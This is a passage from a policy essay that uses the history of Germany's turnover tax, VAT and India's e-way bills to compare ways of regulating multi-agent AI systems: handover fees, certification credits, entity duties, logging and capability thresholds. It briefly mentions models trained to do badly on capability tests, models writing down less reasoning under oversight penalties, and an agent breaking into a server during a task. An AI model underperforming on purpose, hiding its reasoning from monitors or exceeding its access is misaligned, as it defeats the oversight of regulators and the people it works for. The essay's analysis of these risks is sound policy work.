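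The most direct evidence of that would be a record of how often products call other companies' agents before and after a rule. The evidence would be stronger if calls fell among companies the rule covered but not among similar companies it didn't, and if the covered companies began to do the same tasks themselves. Internal documents could help establish the motive, as the cannabis growers' statements did in Washington.

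No one appears to have reported a comparable change for AI systems. No transaction-only rule is in force, so researchers also have no start date around which to look for one. The closest opportunity may come in December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems take effect and providers of those systems will need written agreements with their outside suppliers. Researchers could record now how many outside agents and models such products use, so that they can compare later.

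## Rules that do not depend on where one system ends

No transaction-only rule for AI is in force yet, so legislators can still attach duties to something other than transactions. Germany spent fifty years on a similar problem with its turnover tax, which rewarded companies that did everything themselves. Most of the attempts to fix that tax have an equivalent for AI.

### Half a century of repairs

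Germany introduced the tax in June 1916 to help pay for the First World War. At first it took 0.1% of the price when a business delivered goods, and from 1918 it also covered services. In its 1964 judgment *Zulässigkeit der Verfassungsbeschwerde wegen Dritte begünstigender Vorschriften*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, distinguished external deliveries to another person or company, which were taxable, from internal deliveries between parts of the same firm, which were not.

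At 0.1% this hardly mattered. The rate reached 2.5% in 1923, fell to 0.75% by 1926, then rose to 2% in 1932, 3% in 1946 and 4% in 1951. Complaints rose and fell with the rate, according to the history in the federal government's bill to replace the tax, the *Entwurf eines Umsatzsteuergesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 1963). At 4%, the accumulated tax on a typical finished product was about 10% of its price, ignoring the many exemptions.

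One company that went to court installed electrical equipment it had bought from manufacturers. It paid tax on both the equipment and its own work, although the manufacturer had already paid tax on the equipment. Suppose the equipment was worth 10,000 marks, the installation was worth 2,000, and each seller added 4% to its price for the tax. The installer would have to charge 12,896 marks, while a manufacturer that installed its own equipment could charge 12,480. The difference of 416 marks would be about a fifth of what the installer earned for its work.

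| Year | Attempted repair | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | A power to tax internal deliveries | No government used it |
| 1924–26 | A much lower rate | Complaints faded until the rate rose again |
| 1932 | A power to tax a product at only some stages, at a flat rate | No government used it |
| 1934 | A surcharge on textile firms that both spun and wove | The constitutional court upheld it in 1961 |
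| 1946 | A tax on deliveries between parent companies and subsidiaries | Parliament restored the exemption from 1958 |
| 1951 | A 3% surcharge on firms that combined manufacturing with retail | The constitutional court struck down its legal basis in 1958 |
| 1961 | A narrower exemption for subsidiaries | It was still in force in 1966 |
| 1968 | A value-added tax in place of the turnover tax | It removed most of the advantage |

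The government thought the flat-rate plan would have needed many high rates and caused endless disputes about them. It used surcharges only where the incentive to combine seemed most harmful, because German industry was too varied for a general surcharge. The 1951 surcharge failed on legal grounds because Parliament had authorised "measures" to offset the unequal burden without defining them closely enough. Some firms still never got their money back. In its 1962 judgment *Verfahrensrecht/Abgabenordnung*, the Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof) refused a refund to a company that had paid the surcharge in four years, because its tax assessments were already final.

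### The groups' warning

The hardest question was how to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries. Under a doctrine called *Organschaft*, companies under one controller counted as a single firm, so they could supply each other tax-free. Tax courts had developed the doctrine in the 1920s, and the turnover tax law of 1934 adopted it. The Allies largely suspended it in 1946 as part of their policy of breaking up large companies. When it returned in 1958, a parent that held 51% of a subsidiary could qualify. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Elften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Umsatzsteuergesetzes* (1961), which parliament passed that year, raised the requirement to more than 75%.

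Small and medium-sized manufacturers asked the constitutional court to abolish the doctrine. They said about 3,000 of these corporate groups controlled 25% of production. Several groups replied that abolition wouldn't help the small firms, because the groups would merge their subsidiaries into single companies to escape the tax. They added that company law at least kept a group of separate companies visible to outsiders.

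In *Mangel an Wettbewerbsneutralität des Umsatzsteuergesetzes*, decided in December 1966, the Bundesverfassungsgericht found that the tax put many firms at a real disadvantage. But it let the tax stand until parliament finished the reform it had begun, partly because the government depended on the revenue and partly because the court saw no workable way to strike down only the unfair part. It also kept *Organschaft*, since ending that alone would have favoured merged companies over groups that did the same work.

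It is much less certain how much integration the tax caused. The Federal Fiscal Court had said in a December 1962 judgment that economic concentration had plenty of other causes. The federal government argued the same before the constitutional court, though its finance minister had told parliament in 1963 that the tax favoured vertical concentration. Neither statement settles the matter, because the minister wanted a new tax at the time and the government's lawyers later had to defend the old one.

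The groups that gave the warning had money at stake. Most groups had lost the exemption between 1946 and 1958, but the judgment gives no figures for how many merged in those years, so we can't use it to check the warning. Merger figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the Allies were splitting companies up at the same time. The government took the warning seriously. It said in its 1963 bill that ending *Organschaft* would not have affected firms that had already merged, and might even have encouraged more mergers.

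### The same choices for AI

In the financial report example, suppose a regulator can either charge one cent for each handover or require safety checks. Assume that checking one of the four steps costs two cents, whoever does it, and that checking the finished report once costs eight cents. The table gives the total cost per report.

| Rule | Four owners | One owner, four models | One model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
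| Fee on handovers between different owners | 6¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| Fee on handovers between models, whoever owns them | 6¢ | 6¢ | 0¢ |
| Every seller checks all the steps behind its product | 14¢ | 8¢ | 8¢ |
| The same, with credit for checks that suppliers have made | 8¢ | 8¢ | 8¢ |
| One check of the finished report | 8¢ | 8¢ | 8¢ |

Both handover fees only change where one system ends. The first treats commonly owned systems as one, as *Organschaft* did, and the second rewards the kind of full merger the German groups threatened. An ownership threshold wouldn't change that. If the threshold were 75%, a company that held 70% of a supplier would have a reason to buy a little more.

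A rule that covers handovers between AI systems within a company may do more damage to oversight than one that exempts them, because it encourages companies to eliminate messages an inspector could otherwise demand. A regulator choosing between the two might therefore do better to exempt these handovers and use other powers to inspect them.

The last two rules cost the same in every column, so neither kind of integration makes them cheaper to comply with. This result depends on the assumption about costs. If one test of a single model can replace four separate checks, the developer still saves money by using one model. That saving comes from cheaper testing rather than from escaping the rule, so a regulator has less reason to object to it.

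### Checking the finished work

Duties at final use are the simplest to describe. Whoever sells the financial report would have to test it, keep evidence for its figures and take responsibility for its mistakes, no matter how many AI systems produced it.

The German government considered a similar idea, taxing only retail sales. It rejected this because retailers, many of them financially weak, would have had to pay the whole tax at a very high rate. A similar AI rule could have the same fault. A two-person advisory firm might sell a report made by rented agents and become responsible for the work of a model it could not inspect. It could ask its suppliers for evidence, but a small customer has little power over a large AI company.

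A duty at final use also comes too late to prevent harm done during the work. If an agent breaks into a server while looking for company filings, the damage happens before there is a report to check. A company that makes a report only for itself has no customer, so a rule about sales would not apply to it.

The 1963 bill dealt with a version of this last problem. A manufacturer that built a machine and kept it as equipment would have owed tax on it, even though nobody had bought it. An AI rule could likewise treat a company's first internal use of its own system as final use. It would be hard to say when testing ends and use begins, especially for a model that helps to develop the next one.

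### Credit for earlier checks

VAT removed the build-up of tax by crediting each firm for what its suppliers had paid. In the third row of the table, Agent A's owner repeats three checks that its suppliers have already made, and crediting those checks saves six cents. An accredited tester might certify that Agent C extracts figures accurately from filings. Agent A's owner could then rely on the certificate and test only Agent A's own work and how the parts fit together.

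The German bill also explains why the government rejected two forms of such credits. One would have let firms deduct the full value of their purchases, even where a supplier had paid a lower rate of tax. The other would have credited buyers for tax that an exempt supplier had never paid. Under either, nobody would have known how much tax had been paid on a product. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to give credit because a supplier is on a register, without checking what anyone had tested.

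If buyers needed a certificate to get credit, they would have a reason to demand one, just as Indian firms demanded invoices once invoices earned them a tax deduction. This requirement would raise R, the benefit of having a transaction recorded. It would also create a market for false certificates and lenient testers, so a regulator would have to repeat some tests itself.

The comparison with VAT fails in one important respect, because safety checks, unlike tax payments, may not add up. If Agent C reports every figure in thousands and Agent D reads them as single dollars, each can pass its own test and the report will still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Credit should therefore never replace a test of the whole product. A certificate would also have to name the exact model version and expire when the supplier changed it.

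### Duties on the company

Entity-based regulation places duties on a developer as a whole instead of on each model or transaction. A large developer might have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and let inspectors examine any system it runs. California's SB 53 is already partly entity-based, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. Under entity-based rules, a large developer would gain nothing by moving work from four of its models into one.

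The costs fall on companies that can afford them, but a large developer could leave risky work to small contractors below the threshold, as some owners of hazardous businesses seem to have done. The German law of *Organschaft* suggests a partial answer. It treated two companies as one firm if one controlled the other financially, economically and organisationally. As an exemption, this rewarded common ownership. If the same test were used to add up revenue or computing power, a developer could not escape a threshold by splitting itself into twenty subsidiaries, though it could still use contractors that were truly independent.

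Duties of this kind fit some purposes better than others. An inspector who can enter the company may learn that it has replaced four agents with one model, and whether it tested the result. But a safety plan won't help an investor find out why one report overstated revenue, because that requires a record of the job.

A government could also try to cancel the reward for integration by adding a surcharge to systems that do several steps themselves. In the financial report example, if handovers between models cost six cents, a six-cent surcharge on the single model would remove its advantage. But the right surcharge depends on how many handovers the company would otherwise have used, which differs from product to product and which nobody can observe after the work has moved into a single system.

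Counting stages can even be misleading about which chain pays more tax. The constitutional court noted that a chain of large firms sometimes paid more turnover tax than a chain of small ones. Suppose three firms add 10, 10 and 80 marks of value. With a 4% tax on each sale, the final price is about 105.26 marks. If two larger firms do the same work and add 90 and 10 marks, the price is 107.74, because more of the value is taxed more than once. A surcharge on those larger firms would have added to their existing disadvantage.

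A surcharge could also penalize good engineering. In the data-analysis experiment, a single strong model cost less and was more accurate than the group of older ones, so a surcharge would give some developers a reason to keep the worse product. Tomašev and colleagues list a different charge, a tax on "excessive or dangerous" accumulation of computing power or influence. This tax doesn't require counting stages, but it is based on size. A company could owe it while running thousands of small models, and a small company could do all its work in one model and owe nothing.

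### India's records of goods inside firms

Internal records can be kept on a very large scale, at least for physical goods. A registered business in India must file an electronic document, called an e-way bill, before it moves goods worth more than 50,000 rupees (about $700), even between its own sites. Officials can stop a vehicle and ask for the bill, and the penalty for not having one is 10,000 rupees or the amount of tax evaded, whichever is greater.

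*Within firm supply chains* (Garg, Ghosh and Tan, 2023) used these bills to study Karnataka, the first state to require them for journeys within its borders. Some 1.2 million firms appeared on 86 million bills over about seventeen months. Each bill gave the sender's and receiver's tax numbers and postcodes, and the type and value of the goods. If the tax numbers matched, the shipment was internal.

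Garg and colleagues could therefore measure how often a firm's sites buy from each other, which ordinary tax records don't show. When one site produced an input that another site in the same firm needed, the second site bought it only from within the firm in 38% of cases, only from outside in 58%, and from both in the rest. If sites had chosen suppliers by location alone, about 2% of these inputs would have come from inside the firm. The preference for internal suppliers was weaker for standardised goods and stronger for goods that needed a lot of research.

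If India introduced a new fee on sales between firms, economists could use Indian records of shipments within and between firms to see whether internal shipments rose as sales fell. Washington's cannabis records allowed the same comparison for a single product. To find out whether an AI rule was pushing work into single systems, a regulator would need similar records of work within and between systems from before the rule took effect.

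The bills have gaps that matter for AI. They cover goods but not services, so a firm that writes its own software doesn't file a bill for it. Garg and colleagues couldn't use them to distinguish between two sites in the same postcode. If a firm moved both stages of production into one factory, no vehicle would carry goods between them, so there would be nothing to report. Replacing four agents with a single model similarly removes the transactions between them.

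Enforcement would also be harder. Goods have to travel on public roads, where an official can compare the load with the bill, but messages between a company's own models stay on computers it owns or rents. An inspector would have to check the log against something else, such as the company's computing bills, or choose some jobs at random and have the company repeat them under supervision.

### What to record inside one AI system

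A logging duty for AI needs a definition of what to log, and there is no agreed unit for work inside a model. The Federal Fiscal Court objected similarly in 1962 that full equality between firms was impossible because the terms "single-stage" and "multi-stage" were unclear. The constitutional court accepted that the line between the two was often blurred, but pointed out that some firms were clearly on one side or the other.

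One reply is to record events that any engineer can identify, such as the system starting another agent, searching the web, opening a file, running a program or sending a message. If one model produced the financial report, this log would still contain the searches, the filings and the results of any code, but no separate record of how the model chose the revenue figure. Such a rule therefore preserves much, but not all, of what an inspector would otherwise lose when work moves into one system.

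VAT suggests a second reply, which is to avoid counting internal steps. A tax office needs to know what a firm bought and sold, but doesn't have to decide how many stages of production happened in between. Similarly, an AI developer could keep all of a job's inputs and outputs, along with the exact version of the model. After a mistake, an investigator could rerun the job with one figure in the filing changed and see the effect on the report.

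Storage would cost little. A company that does a million jobs a day, each with one megabyte of text, and keeps the records for a year would hold about 365 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, it would pay $7,300 a month, or less than a thirtieth of a cent per job. The larger costs would be securing the records, protecting customers' privacy and keeping old models in working order. Repeating a job may also give a different answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The developer would have to save the settings that control this, or run the job many times.

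The choice of what to log also affects incentives. A fee for each recorded event would reward systems that produce fewer events, which is the same problem that handover fees have. A duty to keep all written reasoning costs almost nothing per word, but if regulators punish companies for what the reasoning reveals, developers will have a reason to build models that write less of it down. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect on a model in training. A regulator could reduce this risk by basing penalties on what the system did and using the reasoning only to find out why.

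### Standards based on what a system can do

Some duties could depend on what a product can do, regardless of how many models it contains. For example, if a product can find serious flaws in other companies' software, its developer might have to restrict who uses it. Merging the models wouldn't avoid this duty, because the same test would apply to the merged product.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest thresholds of this kind for their market. If an agent's success on standard tests rises suddenly, the operators could isolate it and limit its computing power. They would also look for groups of agents that can routinely solve problems no member can solve alone.

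Capability standards may instead encourage developers to split work across systems. A developer could sell four agents that each fall below the capability threshold and leave customers to combine them. A regulator can't test every combination, since a marketplace with 20 agents has 4,845 possible groups of four, and one with 100 agents has more than 3.9 million. The regulator could use transaction logs to see which agents actually work together and decide which groups to test. Capability standards and transaction logs are therefore more useful together than either would be alone.

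Tests of ability are expensive, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. They also suit rare and severe dangers better than everyday mistakes, because a model can misread a company's revenue without crossing any dangerous threshold.

For some harms, a charge can be based on the harm itself. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text, which makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate. They propose a fee that rises with the new text's similarity to what is already there, so an agent whose text was 95% redundant would pay a lot. One large system would pay the same as four small ones that together added the same text. This works only where the harm is measurable and happens outside the system. An error inside a financial report meets neither condition until someone relies on it.

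### Trade secrets and small suppliers

Companies will object that internal logs reveal how their products work, while transaction logs reveal only what they bought and sold. The objection is reasonable, and a compromise could follow the model of India's bills, which list the type, quantity and value of the goods but not how the firm made them. An AI company could similarly report which models it used for which kinds of work, and keep the full record itself until an incident or an inspection. It could give an outsider a hash of each record, so that nobody could alter the record later without detection. A regulator would find fewer problems in advance, since the company's report wouldn't contain the wrong revenue figure.

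The burden on small firms is harder to deal with. The German government told the constitutional court that a value-added tax (VAT) would double firms' record-keeping and force them to write invoices. Small firms, unlike large ones, often had no accounting department to do this work. In 1959, a commission of tax experts had also expressed strong doubts about the form of VAT the government later chose.

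The 1963 bill explains why exempting small firms, the usual response, can hurt them. Take a 10% VAT and a product to which three firms add $50, $25 and $25. If all three charge the tax, the customer pays $110. If the middle firm is exempt, it can't reclaim the $5 of tax on its inputs, so it charges $80. The last firm gets no credit, adds $25 and then 10% tax, and the customer pays $115.50. The last firm could bring the price back to $110 by doing the middle firm's work itself.

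Exempting small suppliers from safety checks to protect them could also push their work into larger systems. If Agent C's owner didn't have to test its agent, Agent A's owner would have no certificate to rely on. It would have to either test Agent C, probably without access to the model, or extract the figures with its own model.

India's e-way bills exempt small shipments instead of small firms, which avoids favouring one kind of company. But a single AI job may cost a few cents, so a threshold based on price would exempt nearly everything, and a company could split a large job to stay below it. A threshold based on use would be harder to avoid. It could require full records for loan decisions, for example, and none for restaurant recommendations. A government that wants to spare small suppliers could pay for their checks instead of waiving them, so that buyers would get the same credit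 from a small supplier as from a large one.
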